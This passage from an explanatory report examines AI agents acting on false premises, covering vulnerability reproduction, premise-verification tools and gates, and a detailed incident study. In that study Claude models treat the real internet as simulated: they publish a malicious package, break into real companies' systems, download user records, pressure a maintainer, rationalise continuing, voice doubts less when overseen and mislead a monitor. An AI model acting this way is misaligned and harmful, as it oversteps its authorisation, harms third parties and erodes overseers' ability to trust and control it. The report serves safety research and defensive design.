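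Suppose, using invented rates, that reproduction confirms eight of the nine real flaws in the earlier example and wrongly confirms two of the 200 false alarms. Maintainers then receive ten reports instead of 209, and 80% of them are real. At 1.5 hours per report, their work falls from about 314 hours to 15, but they miss one real flaw. Measuring the actual effect would require reviewing the same findings with and without reproduction, and the published counts do not include that comparison.

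The available evidence suggests that findings with reproducers are more likely to be real. In the May scan, which relied on reading code, two of the five supposed vulnerabilities were real faults of some kind. In November, when the findings came with reproducers, 41 of 45 were. The comparison is rough because the first sample is tiny and the scanning system had changed. The May scan also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives among them. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that a report with a working demonstration is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately. Producing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but Stenberg writes that it now takes a prompt or two.

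### What reproduction misses

A flaw can be real even if a tester fails to reproduce it. Some faults appear only when two events happen in a particular order within a fraction of a second, or only on a kind of machine that the tester lacks. AI reviewers may find more of these than older tools did. Stenberg says one of their strengths is that they can examine code for systems on which his team cannot run its usual analysers, and curl runs on more than 110 operating systems. A tester should therefore keep such a finding and mark it as unconfirmed, at least if the possible damage is serious.

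The separate tool may also check for the wrong kind of error. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A program can accept a forged certificate without crashing or misusing memory, so a memory checker could report nothing. To catch this kind of flaw, the tester needs a check based on the rules for which certificates the library should refuse.

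The reverse problem, a reproducible fault that endangers nobody, was far more common at curl. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes reports that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use. In others, the unexpected behaviour occurs every time, so a developer would notice it long before releasing a product. Such reports are correct about the fault but rest on the false premise that an attacker could gain something from it.

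A reproducer can also demonstrate real behaviour when the report is wrong about which behaviour is correct. The one completely wrong finding in November advised the curl team to replace correct code with an inferior version, which would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. An agent with permission to apply its own fixes could have made that change.

To judge whether a fault matters for security, a reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to guarantee. Three of the five findings in the May scan described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation, so developers who had read it would know not to rely on the program in those ways. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes an attempt to supply this knowledge in advance. The foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, used Claude Mythos 5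 to scan 230 code repositories in August 2026. Before the scan, 75 project committees had worked on threat models, which describe what a program must protect, whom it trusts and which dangers its users must handle themselves. The foundation's security team checked each threat model against the code.

Scans that used a threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the AI spent less effort rediscovering deliberate design decisions. The foundation also ranked the findings by how people use the software, so a severe fault in code that nobody reaches did not top a volunteer's list. It also found that, in a separate scanning system, information about a project's design and security assumptions drastically reduced false positives, but it gave no figures.

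## An incident study: agents that took the real internet for a simulation

An agent can find a real flaw and still be wrong about whose system it is attacking. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during exercises that the company thought were cut off from the internet. The models treated what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic kept the full trajectories and could question and rerun the models, so there is unusually detailed evidence of how a false belief led agents to continue when they should have stopped.

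### Four break-ins

In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic runs such tests to measure how well its models can attack systems, so it runs them without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its public products. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the models could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular.

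Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

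Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. In four runs, it failed to get the flag from the intended target, found the real company online and attacked it. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

An internal research model lost its target machine when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. The model mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into a real company's system. When it later recognised the company's name, it declared the system out of scope and stopped the attack.

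In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also got into a third party's machine, where it read one person's private information.

### A belief that made continuing permissible

If the machines were part of the exercise, the model was allowed to attack them and might find the flag, but if they belonged to strangers, it had to stop and fail the task. The belief that they were part of the exercise was therefore a hallucinated opportunity. In three of the four incidents, this belief arose after the model had lost its intended target or failed to get the flag from it. Similarly, the agents tested by Guo and colleagues fabricated files when they could not access the real ones.

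The models did not all believe the same thing, but each belief removed the reason to stop:

| Model | What it treated as true | Why it could then continue | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Nobody real could come to harm | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| Research model | The internet was a replica, and the neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets | Nobody real could come to harm | It recognised a real company and stopped |
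| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | The company had presumably agreed | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | The exercise permitted attacks on them | It used up its token budget |

### Two diagnoses

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The prompt had told the models that there was no internet, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target was not clearly a real one. The models had therefore concluded, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it discussed, had stopped without being asked.

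A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the models as well as the set-up. It also advised testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the model does have access, the claim can mislead it, but the instruction still applies.

By September, Anthropic had settled on two problems. One was biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, or a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The research model's decision to stop also looked less encouraging, because when researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the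 time.

The diagnoses differ mainly on whether the models' initial belief stayed reasonable as evidence accumulated. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, because the prompt implies it. It then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together they multiply the odds that the internet is real by 3⁵ = 243, from 1:99 to 243:99, so the model should now be about 71% sure that it is real. The model could reasonably reject this conclusion only if it thought the simulation was good enough to produce the same signs, which is possible for one website but much less plausible for the whole internet.

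### What Mythos 5 wrote and answered

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because its systems showed the year 2026, which was the correct year. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

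In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described 72% of the tool outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether another 27% were real. It clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. The model could read the evidence correctly, since separate copies usually judged the same outputs to be real when they saw them one at a time. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although its plan had led it to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, an unlikely step in a sealed exercise. Five times, it responded to signs of a real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful, but the comments suggest that the model did not much care whether the internet was real.

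Anthropic also questioned the model about its situation by cutting the trajectory off at chosen points, inserting a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and collecting many answers. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 of roughly 1,880 and was near zero when the model published the package, although it had been using the real internet throughout. Late in the run, the share jumped to about 40% after the harness replaced the long history with a summary. This suggests that the accumulated text had made the model less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects, but an earlier summary did not raise the share.

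When the model admitted a possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers challenged this estimate, the model called it a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

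Under the earlier formula for when to act, an agent that sees a 5% chance that its target is real should hold back if the possible harm is more than 19 times the possible gain. At 1%, that threshold rises to 99 times. Mythos 5 had learned nothing new about its target between the two answers, so the lower estimate only made it easier to justify continuing.

The model also admitted a possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). This hints that the model tells people less than it would acknowledge in private. However, the effect is modest, and the wording of questions generally influenced the answers.

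### A real company, supposedly authorised

Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real and mentioned real users in its reasoning. When the researchers asked whether it was accessing a real company's system, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network.

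The researchers then asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model answered every time that the authorisation did not. It needed no new facts to reach this answer, but in reruns of key moments, its reasoning included questions about the system's ownership or its own authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

The agent was also not very sure of its assumption. When the researchers asked how likely each kind of target was, it gave average probabilities of 47% for a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% for a system built for the exercise, and 25% for a real company with no connection to it. Under the formula, an attack with a one-in-four chance of hitting an unrelated company would be justified only if the harm were less than about three times the value of the flag. The flag was the name of a chat user in a test, while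 the possible harm included the loss of other people's data.

The early version of Opus 4.6 was more certain. In its answers, it always claimed authorisation and never chose an unrelated third party as the most likely owner of the machines. It raised that possibility in only 1% of its reasoning passages. Anthropic is nevertheless less worried about this incident than about the others, mainly because the model repeatedly tried to quit.

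### Giving the research model a way out

The research model did much more to find out where it was, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. It found evidence on each side. The security certificates were genuine, for example, but some replies seemed to arrive implausibly fast. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and concluded that it was in a replica. When the researchers replayed this period, it reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

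Unlike Mythos 5, this model generally admitted its bias when the researchers pointed it out. All its answers conceded the bias at least partly, and 28% also concluded that the environment was real. When asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

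The researchers then changed the instructions to let the model quit without penalty if it believed that a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. To quit, it had to enter a command and give a valid reason. In reruns that started when the model discovered that its target was down, it always quit within four turns. In reruns that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

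This suggests that the model attacked largely because it had no acceptable way to fail. It also suggests that an exit works best before the agent has found a theory that justifies continuing, although the two starting points differed in other ways too. The new instructions combined permission to quit, a working command and a promise of no penalty, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered. The Opus 4.6 case shows that even an agent inclined to quit needs a command that works.

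### Signs of doubt inside the models

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into written descriptions, to look for beliefs that the models had not expressed. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the model expressed no such doubt in the surrounding text. Using a second tool, Anthropic found that internal signals for words such as "probably" were active at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

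The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions consistently referred to rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". The same was true of 10 of the 210 answers in which the research model carried on, but the researchers found no reliable sign of rationalising in the answers in which that model stopped.

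Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence. The autoencoders can produce false output, and the other tool only scores single words. A phrase such as "building a justification" may only describe the text the model was writing, which was an argument for continuing. The results are consistent with a model that had doubts it did not express, but they do not show that it knowingly wrote something false.

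### Other models in the same situation

To test whether other models would behave the same way, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Another AI system simulated the environment, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left the internet on in 43 test runs of Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that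 this caused no real-world harm. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's test | Attempted delivery in the institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
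| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did much worse than the other three models on each test, but the newer models' rates depended heavily on the test. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and its simulated environment was designed to provoke bad behaviour. On Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, at 21% and 22%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same problem, attempting delivery in 32% of the institute's runs. However, it usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were made up, so it might act differently on the real internet.

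In Anthropic's test, Claude models took severely harmful actions only when they regarded the situation as fake in some way. The situation was in fact fake, so the rates of such actions are hard to apply to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues add that the newer Claude models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Those models mentioned the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of their conduct rather than their skill, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

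Anthropic also placed newer models in the original trajectories just before a harmful step. Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, depending on the incident. Opus 5 always declined when it took over from Mythos 5, but almost never when it took over from the research model. A model can therefore behave well in one such situation and fail in another that looks similar.

### Looking for a cause in training

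Anthropic did not find a single cause. One suspected cause was reinforcement learning, which may have rewarded the models for arguing their way around rules. Automatic classifiers found mild forms of this in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, such as a model deciding that a violation was acceptable because the tests would not detect it. If training had consistently rewarded the habit, the rate should have risen during training, but it did not.

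In a rarer pattern that more closely resembled the incidents, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or program was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes, many of them computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The websites really were simulated, so the model was repeatedly in situations where this conclusion was true. Anthropic suggests that such training may bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure.

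The best experimental evidence concerns a few early training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable, but now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more tasks of this kind. Its reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Such training can therefore reduce biased reasoning, but the experiment does not show what caused the bias. Several older models also scored worse than Mythos 5, so the score does not explain why Mythos 5 took harmful actions so much more often.

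Järviniemi and colleagues propose that training may favour models that reach a conclusion partly because acting on it helps them finish the task. This would be a stronger version of the incentive to guess described by Kalai and colleagues, since the model would adopt the belief that lets it score. Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

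### Honest error, biased belief or insincere statement

The models may have made an honest mistake. The prompt was false, and a security exercise is an unusual setting where attacking computers is normally allowed. This explanation best fits the start of each run. It also fits much of the behaviour of the research model, which looked for evidence and found some that was misleading. It fits Mythos 5 poorly, because that model recognised the danger early and then became less willing to admit it as responses from the real internet kept arriving.

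Biased belief explains this pattern better. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the software maintainer in the institute's incident was real and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, though human programmers who use AI assistants often have one. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. A strong initial belief could also push errors in one direction, but a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation because Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did.

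The third possibility is that Mythos 5 did not believe what it wrote. Some of its answers contradicted one another, so they cannot all have been honest reports of a stable belief, and the private-note result suggests it held something back. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it never tried to hide its actions. What it wrote may also have mattered less than it seems to. In experiments that edited the evidence, stronger signs of a real internet changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did, and only an unambiguous statement stopped it from publishing the package.

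Mythos 5 most likely acted from biased belief combined with recklessness, though it may also have been partly insincere. Opus 4.7 simply made an assumption without examining it, and gave it up as soon as somebody questioned it. Better evidence should correct an honest error like that one, but a biased agent can explain the evidence away, and an insincere one may ignore it. Mythos 5's reasoning even led one of Anthropic's automatic monitors to classify the activity as harmless. A block on internet access would have worked in all three cases, because it does not depend on what the agent believes.

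Outside scrutiny of these conclusions is still limited. Anthropic has published a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run and signed an agreement for an investigation of at least eight weeks by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also from METR, covers a different document and is based only on that document. The UK institute's study supports the diagnosis of biased reasoning, but it concerns a separate incident, and its researchers discussed their findings with Anthropic as they worked.

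## Tests of premise verification: checking what an action assumes

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet and still argue that they were simulated. Premise verification gives this judgement to a program or a second model instead of the agent. Checking premises about files and code can take about a millisecond, and most of the warnings are right. Checks are slower and less accurate when the premise concerns what is on a screen or whether a plan will work. An ordinary bargain also rests on some premises that no program can check.

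### From an action to its assumptions

A predicate is a statement that a program can evaluate as true or false, such as "this file exists". Shan and colleagues use predicates to define the check. Let a be a proposed action and s the state of the environment just before it. The set φ(a) contains every predicate that the action assumes, and ψ(p, s) is the result of looking up predicate p in state s. The action's false assumptions are then

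H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false},

and the check flags the action if this set is not empty. It can go wrong in two ways: φ(a) may leave out an assumption, or the lookup may give the wrong answer.

Their program, StateMirror, runs the check in four steps. Suppose a coding agent wants to run a Python script containing the line "from dvc import DVC", which loads an item called DVC from a package of reusable code called dvc.

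1. StateMirror converts the action into a standard form that records the command, the current folder and any code involved. If the command runs a script, StateMirror reads the script as well.
2. It analyses the code and extracts two predicates: importable(dvc), meaning that the package is available, and symbol_defined(dvc, DVC), meaning that the package contains the item.
3. It looks up both predicates in the project's files without running the script or changing anything. The package is there, but its main file neither defines DVC nor passes it on from elsewhere, so the second predicate is false.
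4. It returns a warning that names the false predicate. Without the warning, the script would have stopped with an import error.

The same steps work for an agent's own tools. One agent typed a search command followed by the numbers 100 and 1200, meaning to search those lines of a file. The tool expected a file name where the agent had put 100, so StateMirror looked for a file called "100" and found none.

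StateMirror leaves out any predicate that depends on a value known only when the code runs, and it lets an action pass if a lookup is inconclusive. This reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

### StateMirror against language-model judges

Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions that had produced errors in failed runs of four coding agents. Human annotators judged that 1,401 of these actions rested on a false assumption about the environment and that the other 1,107 did not. StateMirror flagged 1,011 of the 1,401 and wrongly flagged 64 of the others. The researchers also gave the task to three language models and tried a crude version of StateMirror that flagged every predicate it extracted without looking anything up.

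| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share judged correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 82% | 1.50 ms |
| StateMirror without lookups | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 59% | 0.75 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 61% | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 57% | 14.5 s |
| Kimi K3 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 62% | 16.8 s |

The language models did little better than a rule that flags everything. Because 56% of the actions were bad, that rule would be right about 56% of them, and its F1 would be 0.72, higher than that of any of the three models. The models had only a description of the project and could not look anything up, so the comparison shows that looking up a fact is better than inferring it. A model that could search the files might do much better, though it would be slower and more expensive than StateMirror.

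False assumptions are much rarer in ordinary runs, at about 8% of tool calls. StateMirror wrongly flagged 5.8% of the good actions in the benchmark, and at that rate nearly half of its alarms in ordinary use would be false. It did better in a live test, where it monitored 3,829 agent actions without blocking any and issued 50 warnings. In 46 of those cases the action failed immediately, so at least 92% of the warnings appear to have been right. The benchmark probably overstates the false alarm rate because even its good actions had produced some kind of error. The live test does not show how many false assumptions StateMirror missed.

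StateMirror missed 390 errors in the benchmark. It missed 288 of them because it did not derive the assumption from the code or command, or could not reconstruct the relevant file. Only 13 misses came from the lookup itself. Recall was even lower, at 0.532, for errors in runs that eventually succeeded, because many of these errors depended on values or temporary files that existed only while a program was running. When StateMirror also followed two further levels of imports within the project, it found only eight more real errors and raised eleven more false alarms.

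### Fewer failed steps, but no more solved tasks

To test whether agents could act on StateMirror's warnings, Shan and colleagues gave agents 100 of their own faulty actions along with the warnings. The agents corrected 95 at the first attempt, although seven of the corrections introduced a new false assumption. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced one nonexistent name with another. During live runs, the first correction worked in 45 of 46 cases.

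In the main live trial, the researchers replayed 79 runs up to the point where StateMirror had found an error worth blocking, then let the agent continue with blocking switched on. Compared with the original runs, the agent used 11.8% fewer tokens and its average time fell by 15.8%, from 739 seconds to 623. The agent's first replacement for the blocked action ran without an error in 66 of 78 cases, a lower rate than in the earlier live test. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks both with and without blocking.

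The lack of extra successes is unsurprising, because most of these errors were easy to notice. An agent that imports a name that does not exist, for example, gets an error message and can usually work out what went wrong. StateMirror caught these errors a little sooner, which saved the agent some effort. A check that prevents failures with no error message could make more difference to the outcome, but such failures are harder to count.

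### Fixing the correct effect in advance

Althoubi decides what each action should do before running it, then classifies the result as a success, a clean failure or a silent failure, because looking for symptoms would miss silent failures that have none.

Althoubi collected 1,986 valid shell commands (text instructions that operate a computer) for 482 programs and made four invalid versions of each. Some named a program that did not exist, some broke the rules of the command language, and the rest used an option its program did not offer. The verifier checks the grammar, looks for the program, and compares the options with those in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

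All 198 false alarms came from the check on options, where the verifier failed to find an option in the help text even though the program accepted it. The other two checks raised no false alarms and caught every command with bad grammar or a nonexistent program, which made up half of the invalid commands. That perfect detection rate was partly guaranteed, because Althoubi used the same two tools to confirm that those commands were invalid. In real use, the check for programs can miss shortcuts that a user has defined.

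Given this difference, Althoubi proposes blocking a command when the grammar or program check fails, but only warning the agent about a suspicious option. If the verifier also ignores options made of a single dash and several letters, which are the hardest to interpret, false alarms fall to 7.0%. Recall does not change, but the benchmark could not have shown a loss because none of its invalid commands used this form.

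In the tests of code edits, edits that used line numbers silently corrupted almost every file after the code shifted by one line, because a line number includes no code for a program to check against the file. An edit that quotes the code to be replaced has a built-in check, because it can go ahead only if that code is in the file. Edits that named the function to replace were also risky. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of them replaced the wrong function because another had the same name.

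Exact quotations often fail when only the spacing has changed. With approximate matching, 97.7% of edits to altered files succeeded and the other 2.3% were silent errors. When an edit changed several places at once, silent errors rose to 39.3%. Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, accepts a unique match that is exact or differs only in spacing. Otherwise, it requires an approximate match with a similarity of at least 0.90 that also beats the next-best candidate by 0.20, and it refuses the edit if no match qualifies. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but only 51% of its single edits to altered files succeeded, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

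These errors were artificial. Althoubi tried the verifier on only 42 commands and 9 edits written by a real model, and all of them were valid, so the study does not show how many real mistakes the verifier would catch. The verifier also cannot determine whether a valid command is a good idea, since an edit can go exactly where the agent intended and still introduce a bug.

### Blocking changes until the customer is verified

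Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested a premise important to any bank, that the agent has verified a customer's identity before changing their records. They enforced this rule in two ways across 97 simulated customer-service tasks.

One version divided each conversation into phases, such as greeting, verification and execution. If an agent reached the execution phase without verifying the customer, the software sent it back to the verification phase. But the software had to infer the current phase, and when it was wrong, an agent could change records before verifying the customer. The other version ignored phases and held every tool call that would change a record until the agent had successfully verified the customer.

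| Version, using DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed | Agent's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Gate based on phases | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on each tool call | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the gate on each tool call, none of the 467 changes came before verification. The design guarantees this, so the more informative result is that the agent did not complete fewer tasks. It completed slightly more, but it attempted each task only once, so the difference is within the noise. The cost more than doubled because some conversations took longer. The phase-based version probably did so badly because it also limited which tools the agent could use in each phase. Lim and colleagues tested the tool-call gate on only one model and gave that model all the bank documents it needed.

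Written instructions were less reliable than a gate. Adding procedures to the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced the share of tasks with a change before verification from 41.7% to 15.6%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 25.0% to 15.6%. Such rates also depend on the customer. Without added instructions, Qwen3.5-Flash made a change before verification in 32.0% of tasks with one simulated customer and 10.4% with another.

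A gate like this checks only whether a successful verification is on record, so it can still pass a customer who isn't genuine. The vending-machine agent that agreed to sell MacBooks for 5 dollars had mistaken a copied profile for a real employee. If its verification step had compared only names, the gate would have let the impostor through.

### A vision model that checks the screen

Some premises are easy to see but hard to write as predicates. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that automate routine desktop work by clicking and typing. These programs assume that the right window is in front and that nothing covers the button they are about to press. If a cookie notice blocks the click, the program continues as if the page had changed.

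Before each action that could change something, a model that reads images as well as text receives the task, the next action, the reason for it, the current state of the screen and a list of completed steps. It answers "yes" if the action should run now and "no" otherwise. The verifier uses the probabilities of the two answers:

p_no = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

The verifier blocks the action if p_no reaches a threshold θ. For example, if the model gives "no" a probability of 0.60 and "yes" 0.15, then p_no is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80, so a threshold of 0.78 blocks the action. With a higher threshold, the verifier wrongly blocks fewer actions but wrongly allows more. To choose the threshold, the researchers propose running the verifier on past runs without enforcing its decisions, then taking the lowest threshold that interrupts an acceptably small share of successful runs.

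Suh and colleagues tested two models at a threshold of 0.78. They produced actions that the verifier should block by starting otherwise working programs from unexpected screens, such as one with the document closed.

| Model | Correct runs wrongly interrupted | Bad actions wrongly passed | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% in any setting | 17 of 24 (71%) | 1.5 s |
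| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0%, depending on the setting | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1.6 s |

Neither result is good enough to rely on alone. With only 24 bad actions, the better model's true rate of wrong passes could plausibly be from 10% to 47%. The two models might also look more alike if each had its own threshold, because the same value of p_no may not mean the same thing for both.

Wrong blocks accumulate over a run. If a verifier wrongly blocks 1% of actions, it will interrupt about 18% of twenty-action runs (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming its errors are independent. The researchers therefore favour a threshold that avoids wrong blocks, and expect separate safeguards to cover irreversible actions. An agent that places large orders might need a lower threshold.

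The verifier also needed explanations of what the programs' actions were for. Closing an application can look destructive unless the verifier is told that a later step will edit the application's file. In one set of programs, almost no actions came with such explanations, so the researchers had another model write them. This may create a new weakness, since a verifier that accepts a good explanation for an odd action might also accept a false one. The verifier also cannot check actions that leave no trace on the screen, such as an email sent directly through a mail service.

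### A checklist for the whole plan

Checking one action at a time can reveal a problem too late, for example after an agent has cancelled one flight and only then found that it cannot book another. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, tested a method in which one call to a language model writes a plan and another checks it before any tool runs. The checker asks:

- Does each tool exist, and do the inputs have the right form?
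- Does each value come from the user, the starting state or an earlier step?
- Will the agent have the information it needs before it uses it?
- Will any required permission or earlier change be in place?
- Are the planned changes compatible with one another and with the starting state?

If the plan fails, the checker identifies the earliest faulty step it finds and the planner revises the plan, up to five versions. The question about values helps when an input has the right form but is wrong. In one example, an agent tried to delete a contact by giving a phone number where the tool needed the contact's internal identifier. Both are text, so checking only the form would miss the error. Asking which earlier step supplied the identifier would reveal that none had.

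The researchers measured how often every tool call in a run was executable, meaning that the test environment accepted it, and how often the agent completed the task. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

| Test | Method | Runs in which every call was executable | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 200 tasks that combine tools | No plan | 69% | 61% |
| | Unchecked plan | 47% | 94% |
| | Checked plan | 94% | 94% |
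| ToolSandbox, 200 tasks with changing data | No plan | 74% | 59% |
| | Unchecked plan | 48% | 69% |
| | Checked plan | 94% | 63% |
| Airline and retail service, 164 tasks | No plan | 95% | 43% |
| | Unchecked plan | 93% | 51% |
| | Checked plan | 93% | 46% |

On the first two tests, an unchecked plan helped the agent finish more tasks but also led to many rejected calls, from which the agent often recovered. Checking the plan removed most of the rejected calls but, as with StateMirror, did not clearly increase the number of completed tasks. Fewer rejections are still useful because a rejected call may be harmless in a test but can cost money or leave a job half done outside one.

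The check brought no clear benefit in the airline and retail tasks, where the agent talks to a simulated customer. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan made at the start becomes out of date as the customer responds, though they did not test this explanation. In a further experiment on these tasks, they kept the first plan the same and varied the checker. With GPT-5.4 as the checker and up to five versions of the plan, the agent completed the same number of tasks but used about 40,700 more tokens and 177 more seconds per task. With the older GPT-4.1 as the checker, completed tasks fell by 8.5 percentage points, and calls were no more likely to be executable. The size of that fall is uncertain, with a range of 0.6 to 16.5 points, but it suggests that a weak checker can make a good planner's plans worse.

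### Which premises of a bargain a program can check

The agent in the office-chair example believes that the supplier takes 30% off orders of sixty or more chairs, so it expects to pay 84 euros per chair instead of the listed 120. A program can check some of the premises behind this order, but even if a check passes, the order may still rest on a false premise.

| Premise | Predicate a program could test | What remains uncertain if it is true |
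|---|---|---|
| The seller exists | The official register lists the company's number | Whether the seller will deliver |
| The quoted price is available | The seller's page shows that price for that chair | Whether the page is current and genuine |
| The supplier offered a discount | The words of the offer appear in a message from the supplier | Whether the offer covers these chairs |
| The payment went through | The ledger shows this amount going to this seller | Whether the agent paid the right amount |
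| Nobody has already bought the chairs | The purchasing system contains no matching order | Whether somebody bought them without recording it |
| The checkout accepts negative quantities | None that is safe to test on the live shop | Everything |
| The chairs are good value | None | Everything |

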